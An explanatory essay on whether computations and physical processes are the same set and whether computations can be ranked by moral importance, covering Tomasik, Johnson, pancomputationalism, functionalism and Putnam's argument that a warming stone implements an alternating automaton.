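# Are Computations and Physical Processes the Same Thing, and Can Computations Be Ranked by Moral Importance?

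## Computations, physical processes and moral rankings

A computation, in the everyday sense, is what a calculator does with the numbers a person types into it. Many philosophers of mind think that brains compute too, and some think that having a mind means running the right computation. If pain is a kind of computation, then anyone who wants to reduce pain has to know which computations are painful, where they occur and how much each one matters morally.

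*Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), by Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, asks which computations matter most morally. In a note on terminology, it states that the set of computations equals the set of physical processes. Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute replied in 2017 that no fact determines which computation a physical system performs, so nobody can rank computations by moral importance.

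### Computation in the narrow sense

Tomasik uses "computation" broadly, to mean any lawlike transition from input conditions to output conditions, whether or not a computer could carry it out. In the narrow sense, a computation moves step by step through discrete states according to a formal rule. Theorists define the narrow sense using abstract machines, the simplest of which is the finite automaton, which has finitely many states and a rule for moving between them.

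A simple automaton might have two states, 0 and 1, and always switch from one to the other. If it starts in 0, it goes through 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end. An engineer can build one by connecting the output of a NOT gate to its own input, since a NOT gate is a circuit element that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Most automata also take inputs from outside, so their next state depends on both the input and the current state.

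In 1936 Alan Turing described a more powerful kind of machine. A Turing machine has a finite set of states, but it also has an endless tape, divided into squares that hold one symbol each, and a head that stands over one square at a time. The present state and the symbol under the head together determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states and four rules:

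| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q1 | 1 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | 0 | 1 | right | q1 |
| q2 | 1 | 1 | right | q1 |

If the machine starts in q1 on a blank tape, where every square counts as a 0, it writes 0, moves right and enters q2. It then reads another 0, writes 1, moves right and returns to q1. After four steps it has written 0101, and it never stops. The second and fourth rules are never used in this run, because the head always moves to a fresh square and so never reads a 1. They are still part of the machine's definition, so deleting them would formally produce a different machine, even though its run on a blank tape would be exactly the same.

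"Computation" can mean a function, an algorithm or a physical run, and the moral question has a different answer for each. A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs but doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. Addition, for example, pairs 3 and 4 with 7.

An algorithm is a procedure for computing a function. The same encyclopedia entry describes a Turing machine that adds by rearranging marks. It represents a number n by a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 is 1111 and 4 is 11111, with a 0 between the rows. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the 0 and replaces it with a 1, which leaves a single row of nine ones. It then returns to the left end and erases another 1, leaving eight ones, which represent 7. A child who adds in columns and carries the tens computes the same function by a different algorithm.

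A run is an event at a particular time, such as one laptop adding 3 and 4 at noon on a certain Tuesday. Philosophers call a single occurrence like this a token, and use "type" for a kind that many tokens can share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of the string "1 1 2", which contains two types of numeral and three tokens.

Even the adding machine adds only under a certain reading of its marks. Suppose someone counts the ones at face value, so that 1111 means 4 instead of 3 and 11111 means 5 instead of 4. The run that added 3 and 4 to get 7 now takes 4 and 5 and gives 8, so the machine computes the sum minus one. Its rules and the marks on its tape haven't changed, and its table doesn't include the convention that makes it an adder.

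### Physical processes and interpretations

In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik defines a physical system as some subset of the universe. His examples are all particulars: the brain of one South American pilot between 10:00 and 10:01 on a given date, an aphid crawling on one leaf of lettuce, and a minute of a solar flare. A physical process is the actual change in such a system over its span of time. One can picture it as a path through the system's complete physical states at each moment, where the laws of physics and any outside influences lead from each state to the next.

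A gate in a circuit has a voltage, which counts as 0 or 1 only because the engineer decides that low voltages mean 0 and high voltages mean 1. This decision is an interpretation, a mapping from the states of a physical system to the states of a computation. Since a voltage can take uncountably many values and the gate's output only two, the interpretation must map many physical states to the same computational state.

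It also has to respect the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) shows the requirement as a square. Two computational states, s1 and s2, sit along the top, and an arrow between them stands for the automaton's rule. Two physical states, p1 and p2, sit along the bottom, and their arrow stands for the physical dynamics. The interpretation, f, supplies the upright sides, so that f(p1) = s1 and f(p2) = s2. If D is one step of the dynamics and R is one application of the rule, the square closes when

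f(D(p)) = R(f(p)).

Letting the physics run and then interpreting the result gives the same answer as interpreting the initial state and then applying the rule. In a NOT gate, a low voltage leads to a high one, which the engineer reads as 1. Reading the low voltage as 0 and then applying the rule also gives 1.

A mapping can be easy to find. The same entry describes a rock that warms by one degree at a time in the morning sun. If we read its first and third temperatures as 0 and its second and fourth as 1, the rock passes through 0101, like the gate, yet it would be useless as a computer. Philosophers therefore use a separate word, implementation, for the relation between a physical system and a computation it really performs, and they disagree about what the relation requires. Simulation is different from implementation. A program may predict how a river will behave, but that does not show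 that the river computes anything.

### Functionalism and multiple realisation

Functionalists hold that a state is a pain because of the role it plays, whatever the state consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause. This state tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the state to end, and it leads to wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents this. In humans, some kind of nerve activity fills this role, and the stock example is the firing of C-fibres. If a quite different state fills the role in a Martian or an android, it is in pain too.

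Philosophers use the term multiple realisation when one type of mental state or computation occurs in physically different systems. In 1967, Hilary Putnam used this idea to argue against identity theorists, who held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem capable of pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. If a mental kind can occur in many distinct physical kinds, it cannot be identical to any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this inference is valid, so critics have to challenge a premise or limit the conclusion. David Lewis limited the conclusion by arguing that pain might be identical to one physical kind in humans and another in molluscs, just as a lottery with only one winning number per week can have a different number each week.

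Other critics doubt that multiple realisation is as common as Putnam supposed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could still see, apparently using the auditory cortex. Sceptics point out that they saw far worse than ordinary ferrets, and that the rewired cortex had developed some of the anatomy of a normal visual cortex. So it is unclear that the capacity stayed the same, or that the tissue behind it was relevantly different. This is a fair objection to the claim that nature often realises one mental kind in several ways, but a much weaker one to the claim that other realisations are possible. The moral argument about emulated brains depends only on the second claim.

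Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software*, separates two claims that philosophers often run together. Functionalism says that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, and computationalism says that this organisation is computational. The first claim does not entail the second. Anything that catches mice in the right way is a mousetrap, so mousetraps are a functional kind, but nobody thinks that catching a mouse is a calculation. Computational functionalism combines the two claims, and is the view behind the slogan that the mind is the software of the brain. Putnam noticed that a Turing machine's state is defined by how it affects and is affected by the machine's inputs, outputs and other states, and he thought the same of mental states. Piccinini points out that this analogy does not entail that mental states are computational. Putnam drew that conclusion only later, on other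 grounds. On the view he then held, a table of rules describes the mind. Each rule has the form: in state S, on receiving input I, go into state S′ and produce output O. On this model, the belief that it will rain leads a person to take an umbrella only in combination with another state, the wish to stay dry. The same table can run on many sorts of hardware.

These moral theories need both claims. Piccinini warns that if mental states are computational only because everything is, we learn nothing specific about minds by calling them computational. This warning is relevant to Tomasik's broad sense of "computation".

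### Why an emulated brain would count

Tomasik (2013) discusses David Chalmers's thought experiment in which surgeons replace the neurons in a brain, one by one, with silicon chips that do exactly what the neurons did. Thought and behaviour stay the same throughout, and a patient who slept through the operation could not tell on waking which kind of neuron they now had. Tomasik proposes that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you could not tell from the inside which one you were. A digital emulation that runs a person's algorithm on a computer would then count for as much as the original, and hurting it would be as bad.

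An opponent of functionalism will reject the first step and deny that chips that copy the behaviour of neurons must also copy the feeling. In a 2016 note, Tomasik calls the principle slightly inadequate because it presupposes a way to identify which computations are instances of "you", and any physical process can be interpreted as one.

Tomasik does not think that behaving like a person is enough to give a system the same moral weight. A gigantic table that stored a reply for every possible conversation so far would pass for a human being from the outside. In 2013 he judged that such a table is probably not conscious, since "What matters is the journey, not the destination." A year later he allowed it some kind of consciousness, though a shallower one than a person's. In both cases he cares about the algorithm. Inputs and outputs alone don't capture what he values, because the table and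 the person share them. A description of materials is too detailed, because it would distinguish a brain from its emulation even though they run the same algorithm.

### The two steps of the ranking

Let V be a value function that assigns a moral value V(c) to each computation c. Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering gives some invented values: −50 for what happens in a brain during a minute of drowning, −400 for a minute of burning alive, and +100 for an especially joyful moment. Given V, it is easy to rank computations.

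Nobody ever meets a bare computation, though. What people meet are brains, aphids and laptops, and ranking those takes two steps. The first goes from a physical system p to a computation, by way of an interpretation i, and Tomasik writes the result as c(p, i). The second goes from the computation to a value. The whole chain is

p → c(p, i) → V(c(p, i)).

An identity theorist who thought that C-fibre firing was bad in itself could assign value directly to the physical process, without first mapping it to a computation. Functionalists accept the extra step because it allows an emulated brain to count morally. But the value they assign then depends on the interpretation i. If two interpretations of the same laptop yield two computations, V may give the laptop two values, and V provides no way to choose between them.

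A ranking is enough for some purposes. A rescuer deciding whom to save first only needs to know that burning is worse than drowning. But Tomasik wants to add up values across very large numbers of beings, so he also needs to know how far apart those values are.

### What Tomasik ranks, and on what grounds

Tomasik starts with humans. Agony differs from a lazy afternoon, and if every experience has a counterpart in the brain, the two must differ there too. His provisional list of what agony involves includes neural networks that classify a stimulus as bad, aversive reactions to it, negative reinforcement learning (learning to avoid what hurt), attention fixed on the source of the pain, forming bad memories, and trying to escape even at the expense of other goals. He expects neuroscience to add to the list but thinks these basics will probably remain. He finds it plausible that we should also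 disvalue the same operations when they occur outside human brains.

All living things react against damage to some degree, so Tomasik extends some concern to all of them, though for many organisms it may be very small. He sees no sharp break in the underlying physics and concludes that V should not have one either, though it can be very steep. In his 2013 essay, he guesses that a dog matters at least half as much as a human, a chicken at least a quarter as much and an insect at least 1/150 as much, but says that he is making the numbers up. Taken literally, they imply that 150 insects in a painful condition would matter at least as much as one person in a comparable state.

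Complexity matters a lot in these judgements. Tomasik writes a few lines of code in which an object checks its own "mood" variable and smiles if it is set to "happy". Formally, the object reflects on its feelings, but hardly anyone would mourn its deletion. He suggests that this is because a human has so many other processes surrounding the same basic operation. The example also supports his gradualism. A human mind that lost one capacity, such as language, would keep most of its value, but if it kept losing capacities, it would eventually become something like a rock. If no single removal abruptly ends the mind's value, that value must come from many smaller parts. Tomasik says he sees no such critical step, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Someone who believes in a threshold can accept the whole sequence and still insist that one of the removals crossed it.

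In Tomasik's view, the amount of suffering on a planet, unlike its mass, depends on what people choose to mean by "suffering", and so on what they want to care about. He proposes that we call a process conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern for it, whereas most people would say that they care about a creature because it is conscious. The choice still has constraints. Most of us want to treat alike two things that differ only in trivial ways, and which algorithms an insect's brain runs is a factual question for biologists. But two people who agree on all the biology could value the insect differently because they emphasise different things, and on this view neither would have made a factual mistake.

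With a boundary this flexible, even very marginal cases can matter. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaking organisation, Tomasik's interviewer declined to extend any moral concern to electrons. Tomasik agreed that in ordinary talk we apply a word only to things that fit it well. But he argued that an agent trying to maximise a total is in a different position, because a vast number of electrons might make up for how slightly each one resembles a conscious being.

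### Two questions

All of this freedom is in the second step, which assigns a value to a computation. The dispute with Johnson is about the first step, which assigns a computation to a physical system, and it involves two questions.

Tomasik's note on terminology equates the set of computations with the set of physical processes. Whether this is right may depend on whether "computation" is used in its broad or narrow sense, and on whether it refers to types or tokens. A separate question is whether a moral ranking of computations needs objective individuation, meaning an observer-independent fact about which computation a given system performs. Equating the two sets would not settle this second question, because even if every physical process is a computation, someone who wants to rank a pilot's brain against an aphid still has to say which computation each one is, or find a way to rank them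 without saying so.

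## The claim that computations and physical processes are the same set

### An argument in two steps

Tomasik argues that computations and physical processes are the same set. Every computation is a physical process because all computations occur within physics, and every physical process is a computation because it moves from input conditions to output conditions in a regular way. Tomasik concludes that a reader could replace "computations" with "physical processes" anywhere in the essay.

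The argument is valid, so a critic must reject one of the steps or show that "computation" changes meaning between them. The note now opens with Tomasik's broad definition of computation, which covers even lawlike transitions that no Turing machine could compute. Johnson's 2017 quotation of the note lacks this definition. Tomasik last updated the essay in June 2018, so he probably added the definition after Johnson's criticism.

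Johnson had suggested that the equation might be wrong, might be poetic licence, or might refer to hypercomputation, which means computing functions that no Turing machine can compute. The broad definition comes closest to hypercomputation but commits Tomasik to less. It does not imply that nature contains any process beyond the reach of Turing machines, but the equation would still hold if one were discovered, because such a process would still be a lawlike transition.

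Johnson also saw a drawback to this move. If the computations that matter may include some that Turing machines cannot run, conclusions about suffering on ordinary computers no longer follow. Someone who worries about emulated brains must also assume that a digital computer can carry out whatever operations make up pain. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from a definition.

The definition also makes the claim that everything computes a weak one. Physicists already assume that a falling stone follows laws, and saying that it computes, in the broad sense, adds nothing to that. Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, proposes that defenders of any theory on which everything is an X should be able to say what a non-X would be like, or the theory risks having no content. Tomasik's claim narrowly passes this test, because a change that followed no law would not be a computation. Radioactive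 decay is a harder case, since on the standard view two atoms in exactly the same state can decay at different times, so the input does not determine the output. But large numbers of such atoms follow a statistical law, and if that is regular enough to count as lawlike, it is hard to name anything in physics that the definition excludes.

### Four readings of the equation

Imagine a world with only two events. In gate A the voltage rises from 0.3 to 4.7 volts, and in gate B it rises from 0.4 to 4.6. An engineer who counts anything below 1 volt as 0 and anything above 4 volts as 1 would say that each gate turned a 0 into a 1. The claim that computations and physical processes are the same set could mean four different things about this world.

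| Reading | What it claims | In the two-gate world | Does Tomasik's argument support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | Every run of a computation is a physical process, and every physical process is a run | True: two runs, two processes | Yes |
| Type identity | The types of computation are the types of physical process | False: one type of computation, two exact types of process | No |
| One-to-one match | Each computation pairs off with exactly one process, and none is left over | True of tokens, false of types | Only for tokens |
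| Single performance | Each process performs exactly one computation | Unsettled | No |

Tomasik's two steps are about things that occur, so if they establish anything, it is token identity. Tokens then match one-to-one trivially, because each event is paired with itself. The steps don't establish anything about types. Suppose a library holds only novels. The set of novels in it is the same as the set of books, but sorting them by genre still gives different groups from sorting them by weight, and one volume can be a comedy, a romance and a first edition. Similarly, a single event can belong to several types of computation. Gate A turns 0 into 1, but an engineer who took low voltages as 1 and high voltages as 0 would describe the same physical event as turning 1 into 0.

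Single performance is the most useful reading for a moral ranking, because it would give every process one computation for V to evaluate. A counterexample would be a single process that performs two computations. Müller thinks that such processes exist, and that the computations can differ in function or interpretation. Tomasik holds that a person is one computation, that parts of her brain are others, and that the larger systems she belongs to are others again. This puts many computations in one location, but it is not a counterexample, because the brain, its parts and the larger systems are also different physical processes.

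In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) prove that if a natural system behaves like a universal Turing machine under some "decoding map", the same dynamics can count as infinitely many computations. A decoding map, in their terminology, is an interpretation that takes a system's physical variables to the logical variables of an abstract machine. A universal Turing machine takes a pair (p, x), where p describes another machine and x is that machine's input, and produces whatever p would produce from x. For any particular machine p′, we can consider only the starting states that stand for (p′, x) and read each of them as standing for x alone. Under this new decoding, the system computes what p′ computes. This works for each of the infinitely many machines that p′ could describe.

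The proof covers everything a system could do from its various starting states. Different choices of p′ use different starting states, so it does not follow that one run performs infinitely many computations. But even one run can be read either as the universal machine working on the pair (p′, x) or as p′ working on x. Wolpert and Korbel add that many different computations, often infinitely many, fit the dynamics of natural systems that are not universal. An engineer who builds a computer chooses the decoding in advance. Nobody chose one for brains, cells or turbulent flows, and Wolpert and Korbel ask how to pick one candidate as "the" computation. They call the question ill-posed, though they think a general theory has to answer it.

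### Programs that never run

Suppose a programmer writes and saves a program but never runs it. If there is a computation in this case, it has never physically occurred, and Tomasik's first step is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes abstract computation, which mathematicians define and prove theorems about, from concrete computation, which takes place in machines and perhaps brains. Platonists believe that Turing machines and algorithms are abstract objects. If so, a great many exist that no physical system ever implements. Their opponents regard the formalism as a set of descriptions that a physical system may or may not satisfy, so they think a program that is never run describes a computation that does not exist. Some Turing machines could never be physically implemented. For example, one that writes 0101 without end needs an endless tape, but engineers can extend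 a real computer's memory only so far.

Tomasik can set all this aside by insisting that computations are tokens, meaning particular physical instances. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, he says it is better to think of consciousness as physics, with algorithms as approximate models of it, than as algorithms that physics instantiates. The (latter) description makes algorithms sound like separate things that enter suitable matter. On Tomasik's preferred view, an unused program is a pattern in a storage device, and the process it describes begins only when someone runs it.

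This rescues the first step, but a ranking must cover types as well as tokens. Suppose that engineers have written a program that would reproduce a minute of burning alive. The reason not to run it is that the run would be terrible, so V must assign a value to a type of computation that has no tokens and may never have any. Tomasik could respond by enlarging both sets to contain all possible computations and all possible physical processes. The sets would then exclude machines that need more tape than any universe could provide. But the enlarged claim is about kinds of process that could occur, and token identity does not support claims about kinds.

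### Does everything compute?

Tomasik's second step is a form of pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes. In the limited form, each system performs one or a few computations, determined by objective properties such as its causal structure. In the unlimited form, nearly every system performs nearly all computations, usually on the grounds that it is so easy to interpret a system as performing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an ontic form, in which the universe is a computer and everything in it is a computer or part of one.

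Tomasik's step requires only the limited form of the claim, that every physical process performs some computation. A stone warming in the sun obeys physical laws, but that alone is no reason to think it is also playing chess. If the unlimited form were true, and every process performed every computation, each particular computation would still be identical to a particular physical process, but a process would no longer perform only one computation.

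Critics of the limited form usually object that it makes hurricanes and planetary systems compute in the same sense as laptops, so computer science would have to cover every process. Defenders reply that the particular computation a system performs explains its behaviour, and that a rock and a laptop perform very different computations. This reply is fair, but it depends on being able to say which computation each of them performs.

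A scientist can model a galaxy as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell has finitely many possible states and updates step by step according to the states of its neighbours. The scientist can choose how large a region of space each cell represents, how long each time step lasts and how many states each cell can have. A Turing machine can compute the same functions in another way. If all of these descriptions fit the galaxy, someone who holds the limited form must either accept that the galaxy performs all of the computations at once or find one with a special status. The obvious candidate is the most accurate description at the most fundamental physical level.

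This choice is built into the ontic form. According to *Alan Turing's Legacy* (2012), Konrad Zuse was the first to suggest, in 1967, that the universe computes its own behaviour, possibly on cellular automata. Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram later developed the idea. For it to be literally true, every fundamental quantity would have to take finitely many values, and space and time would have to be discrete or emerge from something discrete. Most mainstream physics assumes the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the hypothesis testable in principle but finds no direct evidence for it. Seth Lloyd's version, on which the universe is a quantum computer, can keep continuous quantities, but the same entry suggests that it may just restate quantum mechanics in new terms, with the same empirical content. *Alan Turing's Legacy* argues that the universe could compute even if it is not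 discrete, since analog computers exist. Allowing analog computation makes the view easier to believe but also brings it closer to Tomasik's broad sense, in which almost anything would count as computing.

One speaker in *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (2009) denies that pancomputationalists are merely renaming physical processes. The speaker says they mean that the universe really computes, and that their view is a metaphor only in the way that Niels Bohr's liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus is. But a physicist can use Bohr's model with great success without believing that a nucleus is a drop of liquid, so the comparison supports the usefulness of computational models of the universe more than it supports the claim that the universe is a computer.

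### Computing and fitting a computational description

Müller imagines a ball that bounces a few times and comes to rest, and a pancomputationalist who says that this is all computation. The claim could mean that it is useful to describe the ball's later states as computed from its earlier ones, or that this description explains the later states. In its strongest sense, it means that bouncing is nothing but computing.

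Müller argues that the strongest sense leads to absurdity. If the physical facts depended entirely on the computational facts, any two processes that performed the same computation would be the same physical process, and a computer model of a hurricane would be a hurricane. Kersten's (2026) review, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports the book's related objection that ontic pancomputationalism erases the distinction between a simulator and the system it simulates. A pancomputationalist can answer both objections by saying that the hurricane and the computer consist of very different patterns of cells at the fundamental level, so they perform different computations there and share only a much coarser one. This answer works, but it requires distinguishing computations as finely as physical processes.

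The weaker senses are more plausible, but they face a different difficulty. Müller gives the string 000110111001 and supposes that its first eight digits are four pairs of inputs and its last four are the outputs. Read as written, the output is 1 when the two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. If we swap 0 and 1 throughout, the same string records addition without carrying, in which 1 + 1 gives 0. In a case like this, the string does not determine which function the process computes, and the observer has to decide what the description is for.

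The claim that everything computes is much stronger than the claim that everything can be described as if it computed. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023) attributes the first to Putnam, who argued in 1988 that everything is a computer, and the second to Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can view anything as a computer. Piccinini (2007), in *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, concludes that only the most trivial varieties of pancomputationalism are true and that only the strongest is relevant to the philosophy of mind.

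*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further and argues that computation is always a description that depends on an observer, so the fact that we can interpret a system as computing is no reason to think it conscious. This is a serious objection if computation is meant in the narrow sense, because somebody has to decide which voltages count as 0. It has less force against the broad sense, because the voltage in a gate rises according to physical laws whether or not anyone has labelled it, and Tomasik's second step relies only on that. His premise is therefore true for a notion of computation that does not include the zeros and ones.

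### Counting programs and paths

If "computation" is used in the narrow sense, a one-to-one match between types also fails because there are fewer programs than types of physical process.

A Turing machine's program is a table of rules written as a finite text in a finite alphabet. We can list all such texts by length, and alphabetically within each length, so every program has a numbered place in the list. A set is countable if its members can be listed this way. The set of programs paired with finite inputs is also countable, because a program together with its input is still a finite text.

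No such list can contain every value of a continuous quantity. If someone claims to have listed every voltage between 0 and 1 as an endless decimal, we can construct one that is missing. Its first digit after the decimal point is 3, unless the first voltage on the list has a 3 in that place, in which case it is 7. We choose the second digit the same way, using the second voltage, and so on. This number differs from every voltage on the list in at least one digit. Each starting voltage begins a different path through the system's states, so if voltage is continuous, there are uncountably many possible paths, and almost all of them have no program of their own.

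Tomasik's definition avoids this result because lawlike transitions need not be Turing-computable, and there can be as many of them as there are paths. Analog computers also avoid it because their variables are continuous. The argument shows that there is not a separate computation, in the narrow sense, for each exact kind of physical process. It does not count against token identity, which concerns events that actually occur.

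Even this depends on nature being continuous. Some physicists believe that the entropy in any finite region has an upper limit, which might suggest that the region has only finitely many states. McCabe (2018), in *Universe creation on a computer*, shows that the inference is unsafe. In classical mechanics, each exact state of a system is a point in an abstract space, and a macrostate M is a set of points that look the same on a large scale. Its entropy is

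S = k log |M|,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and |M| is the volume of the set. A finite volume gives a finite entropy but still contains infinitely many points, just as a line one metre long does. McCabe allows that a quantum theory of gravity might yield finitely many quantum states for each region, though he doubts that quantum theory is bound to be the last word. Whether there are more paths than programs is therefore partly a question for physics. If the universe did turn out to be discrete, the numbers might agree, but this would prove very little. Two endless lists can match line by line even if the entries have nothing to do with each other.

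### McCabe on voltages and numbers

McCabe also has an argument that does not depend on infinities. In a computer's memory, as in a single gate, many exact voltages correspond to one logical state. Because of electrical noise, a computer that runs the same program twice will not pass through exactly the same voltages both times. So numbers map one-to-one onto the memory's logical states, but not onto its exact electronic states.

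McCabe's point rules out type identity, because one type of computation covers many exact types of physical process. Johnson relied on an earlier version of this paper to argue that no precise mapping between physical and computational processes is possible, but that claims too much, because implementation doesn't require a one-to-one mapping. An interpretation can map many voltages to the same digit and still respect the computation's rule. Similarly, many exact heights count as "over two metres", and although people choose where to draw that line, it is still a fact who is over two metres tall.

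McCabe's second argument is that computer memory represents numbers only because people interpret it that way. A light switch in the "on" position can likewise represent 1, 0 or the colour black, depending on what people decide. A wind-tunnel model has the same shape as the racing car it represents, however people interpret it, but a digital simulation resembles a tornado only under an interpretation. McCabe concludes that the simulation exists only as an electronic process in a computer, and that a simulated person would not be a person.

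A functionalist can accept the point about numbers and reject the conclusion, because functionalists care about how the memory states affect one another, and one voltage can cause another without anyone deciding what either means. McCabe also denies that a digital computer shares any structure with what it simulates. This is hard to accept, because the states of a good tornado simulation follow the tornado's equations under a fixed interpretation of the computer's memory. People chose that interpretation, but it is a fact about the machine that its states follow the equations under it and would not under most others. McCabe leaves open whether an analog computer could share a tornado's structure in the required way.

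### Fine and coarse computations

Type identity holds if we divide computations as finely as physical processes. Gate A then computes the change from 0.3 to 4.7 volts, gate B computes the change from 0.4 to 4.6 volts, and there are as many types of computation as types of physical process. Nothing is left to interpret, because the interpretation maps each physical state to itself, so c(p, i) = p.

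In his essay on how to interpret physical systems, Tomasik himself says that "the computation" a system is implementing has no objective meaning unless it refers to the equations of physics that the system is playing out. He then considers choosing among computations as scientists choose among theories, by how simple they are and how well they predict the exact physical details. He suspects that with enough data, this method would select the laws of physics. He finds that answer reasonable, but it leaves the functionalist "back to square one", because the aim was to find something simpler and more like an agent than a full account of every quark and lepton.

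Computations specified in this much physical detail cannot have multiple realisations in the sense that functionalists need. A brain and its digital emulation differ in almost every physical detail, so they perform different computations. Tomasik observes that only a biological neuron, not silicon, can reproduce the exact molecular dynamics of a biological neuron. A brain's outputs would even include the antineutrinos it emits when the carbon-14 in its neurons decays. At this level of detail, functionalism becomes a theory on which the physical material matters. Yet in *Flavors of Computation* Tomasik argues that a particular implementation cannot be what matters, because another implementation with the same function does nothing different. His suggestion to replace "computation" with "physical process" fails here, because a functionalist wants to say that a brain and its emulation run the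 same computation, but they do not undergo the same physical process.

Coarser computations restore multiple realisation. Take a device that has four physical states, a, b, c and d, and passes through them in that order before starting again. There are fifteen ways to sort four states into groups, and each group could serve as one computational state. Most of these groupings do not respect the dynamics. If a and b are in the same group, for example, then their successors b and c must share a group too, and so must c and d, which puts all four together. Only three groupings survive:

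- each state by itself, which makes the device a counter that cycles through four values;
- a with c and b with d, which makes it the automaton that alternates between 0 and 1;
- all four together, which makes it a machine with a single state that never changes.

A NOT gate connected to itself also implements the alternating automaton, so two quite different devices can now share a computation. As long as the grouping has to stay fixed over time, it is an objective fact that these three groupings fit the device and the other twelve do not. But no fact makes one of the three *the* computation. If V gives different values to the counter and the alternating automaton, the device has two values. Johnson was too pessimistic if he meant that nothing about a system's computations is objective, but a ranking that needs exactly one computation per system still does not have one.

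The same choice arises for things other than minds. McCabe describes two ways to define a tornado. If it is essentially a body of air molecules that satisfies certain equations of fluid flow, nothing made of another material could be a tornado. If it is whatever realises a certain solution of those equations, it could in principle occur in another medium. But then someone has to say which properties of that medium play the roles of pressure and velocity.

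Discovering that the universe is a cellular automaton would not help either. The automaton would give us a privileged computation at the lowest level, but a brain and its emulation would be different patterns of cells, so this level would be too fine-grained for a functionalist. To find something the brain and its emulation share, we would have to treat many patterns as equivalent. Wolfram holds in *Observer Theory* that observers generally do this. For example, gas molecules can strike a piston in countless arrangements, and the observer extracts only the overall pressure.

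The Brains Blog's *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism* suggests that we stop looking for the one correct criterion and choose whichever computational descriptions best serve our scientific ends. It compares this to counting, where the same object is one pack or fifty-two cards depending on what we count. This advice suits a biologist who wants to predict what an animal will do next, but it helps less with a moral ranking because people who disagree about what matters may also want different descriptions.

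Tomasik accepts that no metaphysical fact fixes the right level of detail, and says that each of us can choose which processes count towards being "you". For his purposes, the level must be coarse enough to ignore carbon-14 but fine enough to distinguish a person from a giant lookup table with the same outward behaviour. Many levels lie between those limits, so two people with the same value function V could choose different ones and rank the same two brains in opposite orders.

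## How ordinary objects can be interpreted as running any program

Hilary Putnam helped popularise functionalism in the 1960s but later turned against it. An appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* contains a theorem that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, so the theorem covers rocks, walls and bags of popcorn. Chalmers (1996) points out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that if there is an automaton that has a mind whenever anything runs it, the theorem implies that rocks have minds. Rather than accept this, Putnam gave up the idea that running the right automaton is what makes a mind.

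The theorem relies on the simple mapping account of what it takes to run an automaton, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Putnam's own early papers. On this account, a physical system runs an automaton if some interpretation of its states respects the automaton's rule, no matter which physical states the interpretation groups together.

### Putnam's assumptions

Putnam assumes that an ordinary system is never in the same maximal state twice. A maximal state is the system's complete physical condition. Putnam argues that even a rock that looks unchanged differs slightly from one moment to the next, because light and gravity from some natural clock keep reaching it. Chalmers notes that signals from several sources might cancel out and let a system repeat a state, but he accepts the assumption because a theorem about every system that never repeats a state would still be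 a strong result.

The proof would fail without the assumption that the system never returns to an earlier state, because a repeated state could need two different labels. For example, suppose a device cycles through four physical states and is interpreted as an automaton that cycles through P, Q and R. Its four states are labelled P, Q, R and P, in that order. At the fifth step the automaton should be in Q, but the device is back in its first state, which is already labelled P.

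Putnam also assumes physical continuity, which means roughly that fields such as gravity do not jump from one value to another. He needs this to argue that each computational state causes the next. He imagines a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows which computational state the rock is in and what is happening at the rock's boundary. From this, the being could work out the rock's exact physical state and, given what happens at the boundary afterwards, what the rock does next. Chalmers objects, among other things, that this proof of causation depends on knowing in advance what the surroundings will do.

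### Seven minutes of a stone

Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, so it should go through the sequence ABABABA in seven steps. He takes an arbitrary system from 12:00 to 12:07 and divides the time into seven one-minute intervals. Each interval includes its first instant but not its last, so no instant belongs to two intervals.

He then collects all the maximal states the system passes through in the first minute and calls this collection s1. The states from the second minute form s2, and so on up to s7. No maximal state belongs to two collections, because the system never returns to an earlier one.

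For example, the system could be a stone that warms steadily from 10.0 to 10.7 degrees, with its temperature standing in for its complete physical state.

| Minute beginning | Temperature (degrees) | Collection | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 10.0 to 10.1 | s1 | A |
| 12:01 | 10.1 to 10.2 | s2 | B |
| 12:02 | 10.2 to 10.3 | s3 | A |
| 12:03 | 10.3 to 10.4 | s4 | B |
| 12:04 | 10.4 to 10.5 | s5 | A |
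| 12:05 | 10.5 to 10.6 | s6 | B |
| 12:06 | 10.6 to 10.7 | s7 | A |

Putnam next defines two larger physical states by joining the collections with "or":

a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

b = s2 or s4 or s6

The interpretation f maps a to A and b to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the stone goes through the states a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which f maps to ABABABA. Each minute until the period ends, the stone switches from a to b or from b to a, so on the simple mapping account, it has run the automaton.

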